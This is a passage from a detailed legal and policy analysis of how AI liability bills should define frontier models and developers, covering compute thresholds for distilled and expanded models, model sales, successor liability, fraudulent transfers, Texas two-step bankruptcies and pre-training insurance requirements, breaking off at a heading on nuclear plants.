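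Their correction for reused models is much larger. Besides distillation, it covers two methods from reinforcement learning, called kickstarting and reincarnation, in which an already trained system helps a new one learn faster. They estimate that reuse can cut the computation needed by up to about ten times, and they offer two remedies:

- Cover the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little computation the student used.
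- Lower the threshold for reused models tenfold, to 10^25 in the United States.

The tenfold figure is shaky. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Several of the distillation results also compare a student model with its teacher, when the useful comparison is with an equally capable model trained from scratch. In one set of results that uses the second comparison, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold saving. The first remedy is safer because it doesn't depend on the size of the saving.

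The third technique, model expansion, adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and then trains the larger model. Published savings in computation range from 20% to 76%, so Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5×10^25 operations for expanded models, or 2×10^25 to be cautious. A rule that counts the computation used to train any weights a model inherits already includes the small model's training, so it only needs to correct for the saving.

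A statute would also have to address models that combine techniques. If a developer both distilled and expanded a model, applying the largest savings in full would lower the threshold to 2.4×10^24, and the bill would cover many models that nobody considers dangerous.

### Counting the work itself

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would instead count the work that went into the teacher. Of their seven principles, these matter most for a liability bill:

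- Count all the computation and money spent on a project, including upstream work such as training a teacher.
- Leave out whatever other people spent on free, open resources that already existed. A developer's own recent releases still count.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Accept reasonable estimates.
- Require itemized accounts.
- Make cost and computation separate triggers, so that passing either one is enough.

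Without the exception for a developer's own releases, Training One could publish the teacher's weights, download them the next day and leave the computation used to train the teacher out of its total.

Because safety work is excluded, a developer just below the threshold has no reason to skip safety training to stay below it. But the word "only" will cause arguments, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. With itemized accounts, a court could at least see what the developer left out and why.

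Separate triggers matter because computing gets cheaper. At Alder's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $230 million. If prices fell by 60%, the same training would cost $92 million, which is below SB 1047's $100 million cost condition, but the model would be no less dangerous.

The main alternative comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Casper and his colleagues describe as a collaboration of major technology companies that represents the industry's interests. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. It excludes calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory, and computation used on versions of the model that the developer discards. Under the brief, separately trained models count as one only if the developer combines them and then trains the combined model.

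The brief doesn't mention distillation. Training One never trained the teacher and the student together, so each model would naturally have its own total, and the student's would be 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count even less. They recommend counting only the large initial training run, because researchers have measured the link between computation and performance for that run, and because regulators could not practically remeasure a model after every round of fine-tuning.

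The narrow method favors large laboratories, which can afford an expensive teacher model and sell several student models made from it. The forum would also accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, so a developer could report a model trained with 1.05×10^26 operations as just under the threshold. Under its proposal, developers would have to report only the best version of each foundation model in a period such as six months. That makes sense for a disclosure rule, but under a liability bill victims need to know about the version that hurt them.

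The broad method favors victims and small companies that build on open models, since the computation used to train those models isn't counted toward the companies' totals. It is hardest on developers that experiment a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, reports that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. If a bill counted every failed experiment, a model's total could be more than double that of its final run, even though most of the extra computation had no effect on what the model can do.

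A drafter can avoid this by counting a teacher model's computation but not a discarded experiment's. The forum's own reasoning supports the distinction. The forum leaves out discarded versions because their information is not explicitly included in the final model, whereas a teacher's purpose is to pass information to the student.

### Tracing every earlier model

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed the broadest definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He starts from a model's output and traces back every computation that could have changed it. If one of those computations used material from another AI model, he traces that model's computation too, and so on. The chain stops wherever a human made a significant change to the material. A model's training compute is the total computation in the chain that produced it.

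This recursion blocks a simple way around narrower rules. Training One could use its teacher to train one student, use that student to train a second, and sell only the second. A rule that went back only one step would count the first student's 10^25 operations but not the original teacher's 2×10^26, which Aguirre's definition would include.

Taken literally, though, the definition covers far too much. Much of the text on the internet now comes from chatbots, and people often post it unedited. A start-up that trained a small model on ordinary web pages could have to count the computation behind every major chatbot, and no court could calculate the total. The definition would work better in a statute if it counted other models' computation only when the developer deliberately used those models as teachers.

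### The student under each rule

Generating training material with the teacher adds a small amount of computation to the total. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A teacher with 500 billion parameters would therefore need about 10^24 operations to write a trillion tokens, which is 10% of the computation used to train the student.

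| Rule | What it counts for the student | Result | Is the student covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Its initial training run | 10^25 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its own training | 10^25 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, first remedy | Whether the teacher is over 10^26 | 2×10^26 | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, second remedy | Its own training, against a threshold of 10^25 | Exactly 10^25 | Not unless producing the outputs counts |
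| Casper, Bailey and Schreier | Teacher, outputs and student | About 2.1×10^26 | Yes |
| Aguirre | The same, plus any models behind the teacher | At least 2.1×10^26 | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first enacted | Its own cost, if the teacher is a frontier model | $23 million, against $5 million | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Its own training and later modifications | 10^25 | Probably not |

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and would probably cover the student. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a recital to the Act that counts synthetic data generation toward a model's total. Adding the 10^24 operations the teacher used to generate data brings the student to 1.1×10^25, just over the Act's threshold, even if the teacher's own training doesn't count.

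### New York's lost distillation clause

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distillation explicitly. The New York State Senate text defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The student model easily qualifies, and would even if an unrelated company had trained it.

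The $5 million condition protects hobbyists and university laboratories. An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill lacked it, so if a graduate student had spent $500 distilling a frontier model, the result would also have counted as a frontier model. At Alder's prices, $5 million buys about 2.2×10^24 operations, and that amount will grow as computing gets cheaper.

The clause had other gaps. It applied only to models distilled from one that met the 10^26 and $100 million test, so the second student in the earlier chain would have escaped. The earlier print also defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Training One could argue that:

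- the student is the same size as the teacher
- the teacher graded the student's answers in reinforcement learning, which is not supervised learning
- the student is noticeably worse than the teacher at most tasks, though it may be just as good at the one that caused the harm

The 2026 amendments removed the clause. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained when she signed the original act that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article, and its new definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause or cost test. The National Law Review lists distilled models as still covered, but the amended text does not support this.

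The state could argue that the student falls under the "material modifications" to an earlier model, which the new definition still counts. This argument is weak because the student has its own weights and is not a modified copy of the teacher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' laws as identical in scope, so California has the same gap.

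The teacher remains a frontier model. If the Alder group has enough revenue to make Training One a large developer, the New York State Senate text requires Training One to assess catastrophic risks from using the teacher internally and to send summaries to the state, normally every three months. Training One doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student, the model that customers use.

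### A rule for teachers

For a liability bill, a better clause would add a teacher's training to the student's total if the student's developer or an affiliate trained the teacher, or if the developer had permission to train on its outputs. It would apply regardless of the number of intermediate students, the training technique or the relative size of the models. A minimum of about 2×10^24 operations for the student's own training would serve the same purpose as the $5 million condition without depending on prices.

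Unauthorized distillation needs separate treatment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it lets malicious actors copy a model's core abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. If a company distills a model without permission, the law should count the teacher model's computation toward the company's total. Otherwise, the company would be better off than one that asked permission. The teacher's developer should not automatically be liable for a copy it tried to prevent, but victims could still sue it for negligence if it left its model poorly protected.

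Victims would also have to discover that a teacher existed. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware used and the other on the number of parameters. Either method would give about 10^25 for the student and reveal nothing about the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly argue that if a developer never releases the teacher, a rule that covers its students works only if regulators check for models kept in-house. Requiring an itemized account of the compute behind every large model on the market, with a penalty for leaving out a teacher, would help victims find out whether there was one.

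### Whether computation still indicates danger

A more basic objection is that even a perfect count would not identify the dangerous models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, initial training accounted for 90–99% of a model's total training compute, and more of it reliably made the model more capable. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rules often don't count the compute these methods use.

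In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model in two separate ways. The model solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after training on outputs from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The computation used to train the smaller model would be a poor guide to the second result.

Much of this is an objection to counting too little computation. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act already include reinforcement learning, and a rule for teacher models would cover distillation and much synthetic data. But better counting can't account for improvements in training methods, which let developers build more capable models with the same computation. OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, yet outside researchers estimate that it took less computation to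 train.

Counting only training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can often do better when it works longer on a problem or makes many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. They would add to the training total the amount of training compute that the extra inference replaces.

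That correction is hard to use in a liability bill, because customers often decide how long to run a model and the developer cannot know their choices before training. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, which limits its commercial appeal. That expense offers less protection against catastrophes, because an attacker who needs to find one flaw in a power grid's software might pay 1,000 times the usual price for a single answer. A bill could count the highest level of inference that the developer offers to customers, but that would not cover a model whose weights are public.

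A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Many of them may be unremarkable by then.

Covering too many models does less harm in a liability bill than in a regulatory one. A safety regulation imposes work on every developer it covers, but the ARCH Act would require payment only after catastrophic harm. The developer of a harmless model would owe nothing, although it might pay more for insurance. A liability bill can therefore set a lower compute threshold than a transparency law, or no threshold at all, as in Rhode Island's H 8052.

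### Testing what the model can do

The alternative is to define a frontier model by its abilities. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, came close to this. It covered models trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Alder's student performed as well as such a model, the state would have had a good argument that the bill covered it. The final bill dropped this test and used fixed thresholds for computation and cost.

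Fixed thresholds still have the advantage that developers can apply them before training. Under a capability test, a developer might wrongly expect not to be liable and so have less reason to buy safety testing. Benchmarks also go out of date, and a general benchmark may not measure the ability that makes a model dangerous.

A legal test based on capability could even discourage developers from testing their models. If liability depends on what a developer knew its model could do, the developer is safer not looking for dangerous abilities. A bill should therefore base liability on what the model could actually do, and require developers to preserve the weights of every model they sell so that independent experts can test the model after an accident. The results would settle who pays, though developers would still face some uncertainty beforehand.

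The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold. Under a liability bill, a court could make that decision instead. Victims would rely on the compute threshold where they could, and otherwise try to prove that the model was as capable as those above it.

If abilities decide what counts as a frontier model under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, a sufficiently capable student qualifies. If Training One trained both the student and the teacher, it also meets the bill's separate computing condition because it trained the teacher. If Training Two had trained the student instead, Training Two would not meet that condition, but Training One could still be liable because its teacher contributed to the student's abilities.

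But a company that built an equally dangerous model with 5×10^25 operations and no large teacher model would not be covered, however the bill defined a frontier model, because none of its training runs would exceed the threshold. A capability test would reach that company only if the drafters made the test an alternative to the compute threshold instead of an additional condition.

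## Selling the model, splitting the company or going bankrupt

A model can cause harm years after its training ends. By then the company that trained it may have sold the weights, paid its cash to its owners or gone bankrupt. A definition of developer that worked when the model was trained may no longer cover anyone who can pay the victims.

Suppose Training One carried out all 1.3×10^26 operations of Alder's training. It then sold the weights for $300 million to Cedar, an unrelated company that has never trained a large model. Cedar put the model on the market, and two years later the model caused the $10 billion accident.

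### Who is the developer after a sale

Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, a developer is a company that "conducted or directed" a large training run in the past and "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model now. A sale of the model can therefore leave the seller meeting only the first condition and the buyer only the second.

| Company on the day of the accident | Ran the training | Has a frontier model | Developer, read literally? |
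|---|---|---|---|
| Training One, having sold everything | Yes | No | No |
| Training One, having kept a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | No | Yes | No |
| Cedar, if it had also trained a large model of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition refers to "a" frontier model, which need not be the one that caused the harm, so a laboratory that sells one of its five models is still a developer. The gap matters for a company with only one model, and a group can easily create such companies by putting each model in a separate subsidiary.

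Victims would argue that the court should apply both conditions as of when Training One trained and sold the model. That is probably the better reading, because the bill declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model to be the dangerous activity, and Training One met both conditions while it was doing those things. But it doesn't help victims against Cedar, which has never conducted a large run. Training One also cannot pass the liability on by contract, because the bill bans such agreements. A promise by Cedar to cover the liability would be void even if Cedar could afford to pay.

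The chain-of-development clause lists any developer that released the weights, but it does not close the gap because a company that does not meet the main definition cannot be in the chain.

The open-weight clause is more promising. It makes a frontier developer that "releases model weights" strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use of them or from any model derived from them. Training One still controlled the model when it handed over the weights, so it was a developer at the relevant time. It is less clear whether a private sale is a "release". The clause's heading refers to open weights, which suggests publication, but the text doesn't require it.

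This clause also covers only harm within five years of the release, while the bill's general rule has no such limit. If the accident happened in the sixth year, the two sides would swap arguments. Training One would argue that the sale was a release and its liability had expired, and the victims would argue that the sale was an ordinary transfer under the general rule.

The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate version, provided that if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient "shall be considered the large developer" from then on. The clause was still in the bill that went to the governor, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendments, in the New York State Senate text, repeal the whole article and replace it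 with one that has no equivalent clause.

The old clause would have covered Cedar, but it had two weaknesses that would be serious in a liability bill:

- **It seems to have released the seller.** The recipient became "the" developer, not an additional one. A group could therefore have moved responsibility to a new company with no money by selling it the model.
- **Keeping one right defeated it.** If Training One retained a licence to use the model for research, it had not transferred everything, so Cedar would not have become a developer.

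Under the amended act, Training One remains a frontier developer after the sale because it is still a company that "has trained" a frontier model. It would also have to publish a transparency report before the sale, because the act defines deploying a model to include making it available to a third party for use or copying. Training One has to report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it could argue that the sold model is no longer its own. Cedar could offer the model to millions of people without publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents, because it never trained anything.

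The sale does require a large developer to renew its ownership disclosure, but the required contents don't include the buyer's name.

### When a buyer inherits the seller's debts

If no statute makes Cedar liable, victims can turn to successor liability, the law on when a buyer owes the seller's debts. Whether Cedar owes them depends first on the form of the deal. If Cedar had bought Training One's shares, Training One would still owe its own debts. If the two had merged, the merged company would owe the debts of both. But a company that buys only assets, such as a factory or a set of weights, normally does not take on the seller's debts.

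Courts recognize four traditional exceptions. The buyer pays if:

1. it agreed to take on the debts, expressly or by implication
2. the sale was a merger in substance (a "de facto merger"), usually because the seller's owners received shares in the buyer and the seller then closed
3. the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, with the same owners and managers under a new name
4. the parties arranged the sale to escape the debts

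*Knapp v. North American Rockwell* (1974) shows why courts look past the form of a sale. A worker injured his hand in a machine whose maker had exchanged nearly all its assets for Rockwell shares and later dissolved. His suit against the maker failed because of time limits or restrictions on suing dissolved companies, according to Past Paper Hero's *Knapp v. N. Am. Rockwell Corp*, a summary for law students. A federal appeals court let him continue against Rockwell, which might be liable through a de facto merger or as a continuation of the maker. The same court later applied the de facto merger theory in a Superfund case, where Chief Judge Scirica upheld a buyer's liability for lead contamination left by a defunct battery company.

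None of the four exceptions fits Cedar, which paid cash and has no owners in common with Alder. The result would be different if Training One had sold the model to a new company, Alder Training Three, and transferred its engineers too, because that looks like a mere continuation. Even then, Training Three might have no more money than Training One did.

California and a few other states have a fifth exception. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), the California Supreme Court held a buyer liable for a defective ladder that its predecessor made, because the buyer had continued the same product line, benefited from the old company's goodwill and left the injured man with nobody else to sue. Victims could argue that Cedar continued Alder's product line. But most states have rejected this exception, and courts developed it for manufacturers of physical goods.

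### Taking the money out

A sale at a fair price doesn't make Training One poorer, because it gets cash equal to the value of the weights. How much the victims can recover depends on where that cash goes. Suppose Training One's $500 million is now all in cash, including the $300 million from Cedar, and it pays Holdings a $300 million dividend.

Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors reverse some payments, such as certain dividends, and doesn't always require proof of fraud. Creditors can prove that the company made the transfer to "hinder, delay, or defraud" them. Or they can show that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value and was already insolvent or became insolvent because of the transfer. A company receives nothing in return for a dividend, so the argument on the second ground would be about solvency.

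A company is insolvent if its debts exceed its assets. Courts usually value a debt that may never arise by multiplying its amount by its probability, as Judge Richard Posner did in *In re Xonics Photochemical* (1988). In the earlier example, an untested model had a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. If the law keeps Training One liable after the sale, its expected debt is $200 million. Training One has exactly $200 million left after the dividend, so it isn't insolvent, and Holdings could remove the entire sale price. If Holdings' experts put the risk at 0.1%, the expected debt would be $10 million and Holdings could remove $490 million.

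Under the uniform act that most states have adopted in some form, only creditors whose claims arose before the transfer can use the insolvency test. People the model hurts later must prove intent, or show that the transfer left the company with unreasonably small assets for its business or with debts it should have known it could not pay.

The deadlines are an even greater problem. Under federal law, a bankruptcy trustee can recover only transfers made within two years before the bankruptcy filing. Most states allow suits within four years of the transfer or, if the company intended to defraud creditors, within one year of the transfer's discovery if that is later. If Training One paid the dividend in 2028 and the accident happened in 2034, the four-year deadline passed in 2032, before there were any victims. The ARCH Act allows suits for six years after the injury is discovered, so the victims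 could sue Training One until 2040. But that limit applies only to suits under the act, not to suits to recover the dividend, and Holdings would already have legally emptied Training One.

A successful fraudulent-transfer claim also recovers only what the company gave away, not money that the parent never put into the subsidiary. Recovering the dividend would bring Training One back to $500 million, or 5% of the harm.

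### The Texas two-step

A group that already faces lawsuits can try to separate its liabilities from its assets by dividing the liable company. Texas law allows a company to split into two in a "divisional merger" and choose which new company receives each asset and debt. According to UT Law CLE's *The Texas Two Step*, the old company usually assigns its operations to one new company and its mass-tort liabilities to another, and then ceases to exist. The company with the liabilities files for Chapter 11, the part of federal bankruptcy law for reorganizing a business.

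A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Bankruptcy judges have often extended this protection to the rest of the corporate group while the case lasts, so the healthy companies get many of the benefits of bankruptcy without going bankrupt.

Georgia-Pacific was the first company to do this, in 2017. Maclay, a bankruptcy lawyer critical of the tactic, told a Senate committee in 2022 that five companies had used it, and that all five were profitable and together had more than $80 billion in assets.

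Johnson & Johnson's case is the best known. By October 2021, more than 38,000 people with ovarian cancer and over 400 with mesothelioma had sued over its talcum powder, and the company had spent about $4.5 billion on verdicts, settlements and lawyers, according to Cadwalader's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Affiliate LTL’s Talc Liability Chapter 11 Filing* (2023). The group split its consumer subsidiary in two. A new consumer company took the business, while LTL Management took the talc liabilities and filed for bankruptcy within days.

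Under a funding agreement, J&J and the new consumer company promised to pay LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, which was about $61.5 billion. The agreement was meant to answer the objection that the split cheated the claimants, but the bankruptcy failed because of it. In the Third Circuit's *In re LTL Management LLC* (2023), Judge Thomas Ambro held that a company must be in financial distress to file in good faith. He looked at LTL's own finances, including its right to J&J's money, and found it "highly solvent". LTL's lawyer had told the bankruptcy court that $2 billion was more than LTL could reasonably owe.

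Ambro acknowledged the irony that a more generous parent makes its subsidiary less eligible for bankruptcy. He also warned that if LTL gave up its funding to look poorer, creditors might challenge that as a transfer for less than fair value. He did not decide whether divisional mergers are improper in themselves.

LTL filed again in April 2023, the same day its first case formally ended, with a weaker funding agreement. The bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case in July, again because LTL was not in sufficient financial distress.

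For its third attempt J&J went to Texas. It created Red River Talc in August 2024, and the new company filed in Houston a month later with a plan already drafted. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains that the plan offered a trust of about $9 billion to more than 90,000 claimants. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected it and dismissed the case for several reasons:

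- The plan needed the support of 75% of the claimants who voted, and he could not trust the count. Thousands of people had received too little time to vote, and some law firms had voted for clients without authority.
- The plan would have protected more than 700 other companies and people, in some cases from claims that had nothing to do with Red River's liability.
- It released claims against them without each claimant's consent.

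Lopez also noted that Red River had no operating business and no jobs to save. The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes him as saying that no single factor required dismissal, but that all together did. J&J announced it would return to the ordinary courts.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, has been more favorable to the tactic. It generally dismisses a Chapter 11 case for bad faith only if reorganization is also futile, which is hard to show when a subsidiary has a rich parent funding it. In New Jersey, that kind of funding led to the dismissal of LTL's case.

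Bestwall, the company that took on Georgia-Pacific's asbestos liabilities, has been in bankruptcy there since 2017. It had about 64,000 claims pending when it filed, according to WFAE's *The asbestos Texas two-step* (2026). The court has shielded Georgia-Pacific as well as Bestwall. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that the bankruptcy court had jurisdiction regardless of the company's financial condition. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 1 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026). That August the bankruptcy judge refused to appoint an independent trustee, citing progress in settlement talks.

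A second case could still change the law. In February 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit panel refused to lift the stay for people suing over asbestos products made by CertainTeed, which had moved those liabilities to a separate company, DBMP (Thompson Coburn, *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC*). In September, CertainTeed claimants asked the Supreme Court to decide whether financially healthy companies can use the two-step at all (Wittenberg 2026, *Asbestos Claimants Ask Justices To Take On 'Texas Two-Step'*). In October, Sullivan (2026) reported in *State AGs Take Aim At 'Texas Two-Step' In Brief To Justices* that 20 states and the District of Columbia had urged the Court to hear a challenge to the tactic, arguing that it threatens their power to enforce their own laws.

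Congress could settle the question by statute. *‘Texas Two-Step’ Bankruptcy Tactic Targeted Again by Lawmakers* (Serrano-Román, 2026) describes bills that members of both parties introduced in April 2026. The bills would require courts to treat such filings as made in bad faith and would let suits against the healthy affiliates continue. A similar 2024 bill did not pass.

Alder would have little use for a two-step if its parent were not liable. J&J had to move liabilities out of a company that already had valuable assets, which gave claimants a transaction to attack. Training One never had the group's $40 billion, so it could file for bankruptcy after the accident without such a transaction. With $500 million against $10 billion of claims, it would clearly be in financial distress.

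Splitting the company becomes attractive once a statute makes the parent pay. Holdings would then owe $9.5 billion and could use Texas law to split itself, leaving that debt in a company with $1 billion. Drafters of a rule on parent liability therefore have to account for this response.

### What *Purdue* protects

A parent whose subsidiary is bankrupt usually wants a permanent release from its own liability. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court made such releases much harder to get. Purdue made the opioid OxyContin, and members of the Sackler family, who owned it, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the years before it went bankrupt. They offered to return up to $6 billion if the bankruptcy plan ended all opioid claims against them, including those of victims who had not agreed. The Court held 5–4 that bankruptcy law doesn't authorize such a release for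 someone who is not bankrupt.

The Court did not decide what counts as consent, or whether a plan could release third parties if it paid their victims in full. Red River argued that its plan would pay victims in full. Lopez disagreed because a jury had already awarded more against J&J than the plan would pay, and he added that the appeals court above him had long prohibited such releases.

*Purdue* protects AI victims more strongly than people with asbestos diseases. Congress wrote an exception for asbestos that allows a bankruptcy plan to send claims against certain third parties to a trust if 75% of the voting claimants agree. J&J and Georgia-Pacific both relied on that exception. AI has no such exception, so Holdings could not use Training One's bankruptcy to extinguish a victim's own claim against Holdings without the victim's consent.

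But *Purdue* doesn't protect claims that belong to the bankrupt company. When a company files for bankruptcy, the right to recover its fraudulent transfers passes to the bankruptcy estate. Many courts treat general veil-piercing claims the same way, and in *In re Emoral* (2014) the Third Circuit treated a successor-liability claim this way too. In Chapter 11, the company's existing managers normally run the estate. Because Holdings appoints Training One's board, Training One could control the claim against Holdings and, with the judge's approval, settle it cheaply.

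Victims can ask for permission to pursue such claims themselves. In the CertainTeed case, Judge Craig Whitley said that the two-step "appears" prejudicial to claimants and is open to challenge, but concluded that claimants would need this permission to attack it as fraudulent, according to Haynes Boone's *Texas Two Step Creates Unique Restructuring Opportunity But Not Without Challenges*.

This gives drafters a strong reason to make the parent directly liable to victims. If Holdings itself owes damages under the statute, the claim belongs to the victims, and Training One's managers cannot settle it.

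### What a state can add

Four additions would deal with most of these problems:

1. Whoever trained a frontier model remains its developer after selling it. Whoever acquires the weights, other than under a public licence, becomes a developer as well.
2. A developer must notify the attorney general 90 days before it transfers a frontier model or divides itself, and must identify the recipient and its assets.
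3. Creditors can challenge a developer's payments to its owners and affiliates for ten years, and people hurt later have the same rights as existing creditors.
4. If a liable company divides, each resulting company owes the whole debt.

The first rule makes Cedar and Training One jointly liable. Superfund law works similarly, since a company that owned a site when the pollution occurred can't end its liability to the government by selling the land. Cedar might remove the model's safeguards, which Training One couldn't prevent, so the bill could excuse a seller when the buyer's own later training gave the model the dangerous ability. In other cases, lasting liability gives Training One a reason to check that its buyer is careful and can pay damages, much as the oil companies Brooks studied avoided contractors that couldn't pay for a spill.

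Notice is useful only if the state can act on it. Federal law prohibits transferring a nuclear plant's licence, even indirectly by selling the company that holds it, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent. A state might similarly let its attorney general block a transfer until the buyer shows that it can pay. That would slow ordinary acquisitions, which start-ups depend on, so the power should probably apply only to models above the threshold.

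The ten-year period would have covered Alder's 2028 dividend when the accident happened in 2034. It would also make a developer's dividends less certain for a long time, but a safe harbor for companies that keep enough insurance would reduce that uncertainty. The last rule would stop Holdings from leaving its debt in a company with $1 billion, although Holdings would argue that Texas law governs the effects of a Texas division.

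### Where federal bankruptcy law takes over

A state cannot stop a company from filing for bankruptcy, exempt its own residents from the automatic stay or declare that a two-step filing is in bad faith, because federal law controls all three. Federal law also sets the order in which creditors get paid, so a state clause putting AI victims first would have no effect in bankruptcy. A lien that arises only when the developer becomes insolvent would not protect them either, because a trustee can cancel it.

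Longer look-back periods work better because the federal two-year limit isn't exclusive. A trustee can generally also use a state's fraudulent-transfer law if an actual creditor could have used it when the company filed for bankruptcy. But the trustee would recover the money for all creditors, so Training One's lenders would share it with the victims.

The stay also has an exception for governments enforcing health and safety laws. An attorney general could continue a case to shut down a dangerous model or to establish the amount of a penalty, but could not collect the money outside the bankruptcy. This is a practical reason for a bill to give enforcement powers to the state as well as victims, as the ARCH Act does.

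Sales in bankruptcy are harder to control. A court can let a company sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's interests, and courts have often read this to include successor liability. Cedar might therefore buy the weights from a bankrupt Training One and owe nothing for the earlier accident. But after General Motors sold its business in its 2009 bankruptcy, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the new company could not use the sale order to block claims by owners of cars with faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known about the defect and had not given them proper notice of the sale. The order also did not cover claims based on the new company's own conduct. A state could similarly make Cedar liable for harm the model causes after Cedar starts running it.

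These clauses add no money to Training One, so victims must still compete with its other creditors for whatever money it has. Insurance or a trust fund set up for victims before training begins can avoid that competition, because money that never belonged to the company generally stays out of its bankruptcy.

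## Requiring money or insurance before training begins

Most of the clauses so far are ways to recover money after a model has caused harm. If the developer is an independent start-up with $500 million, there is very little to recover beyond that sum. A legislature could instead prohibit a company from training or releasing a frontier model until it proves that it can pay for an accident. Lawyers call this a financial responsibility requirement. Car owners in nearly every state already meet a small one by buying liability insurance.

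### Five kinds of proof

The simplest requirement is minimum capital, which means the company has to hold a set amount of its own assets, as banks do. Under compulsory insurance, an insurer promises to pay victims up to a limit in return for a premium. A surety bond also protects victims, but the company still owes the money, because the surety, usually an insurer, claims it back after paying. Under a parent guarantee, the parent company promises to pay whatever its subsidiary does not. In an industry pool, companies in the same business agree to share the cost of an accident at any one of them.

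| Proof | Who bears the loss | Who outside the developer has a reason to check safety | If the developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | The developer's owners | Nobody | Victims compete with other creditors |
| Insurance | The insurer, up to the limit | The insurer | The insurer still pays |
| Surety bond | The developer, or the surety if the developer cannot repay it | The surety | The surety still pays |
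| Parent guarantee | The parent | The parent | The parent pays, if it is solvent |
| Industry pool | The other members | The other members | The other members pay |

A minimum capital requirement protects victims least, because a company can meet it and then lose the money months later. A bill could make the company keep the money in a trust for victims, but then the company could not spend it on anything else.

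### Ships and waste sites

The Oil Pollution Act, the 1990 law whose effects Brooks studied, requires most ships over 300 gross tons to have a certificate of financial responsibility in American waters. The Coast Guard issues one when the ship's operator shows insurance, a bond, a guarantee or enough assets to cover its maximum liability under the Act. Since March 2023, a large double-hulled tanker has needed coverage of $2,500 per gross ton, or $150 million for a tanker of 60,000 tons. The government and other claimants can demand payment directly from the guarantor, which cannot use most of the defences it would have against its own customer. A company whose only asset is one ship can therefore still operate, but only if a solvent guarantor covers its liability.

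The certificate guarantees payment only up to the owner's liability limit. In 2004 the tanker *Athos I* hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River, and the cleanup cost $133 million. The Act limited the owner's share to about $45 million, so a federal fund, financed largely by a tax on oil, reimbursed the owner for the other $88 million. An owner that breaks a federal safety rule can lose its limit, but the guarantor still owes only the amount on the certificate.

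Federal hazardous-waste rules rely more on parent companies. A landfill owner has to show that it can pay to close the site and that it has cover of $1 million for each sudden accident and $3 million for each gradual leak, amounts set in 1982. A parent can guarantee these sums if it passes a financial test. One version of the test requires an investment-grade credit rating and a tangible net worth of at least six times the amount guaranteed. Tangible net worth leaves out assets like patents and goodwill, so it would exclude much of an AI laboratory's value.

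Such a test relies on past accounts, and a company can fail soon after passing it. Outside guarantors can fail too. In 2000, Frontier Insurance lost the federal approval it needed to issue financial assurance just as the waste company Safety-Kleen, which had obtained much of its assurance from Frontier, went bankrupt.

### Nuclear plants

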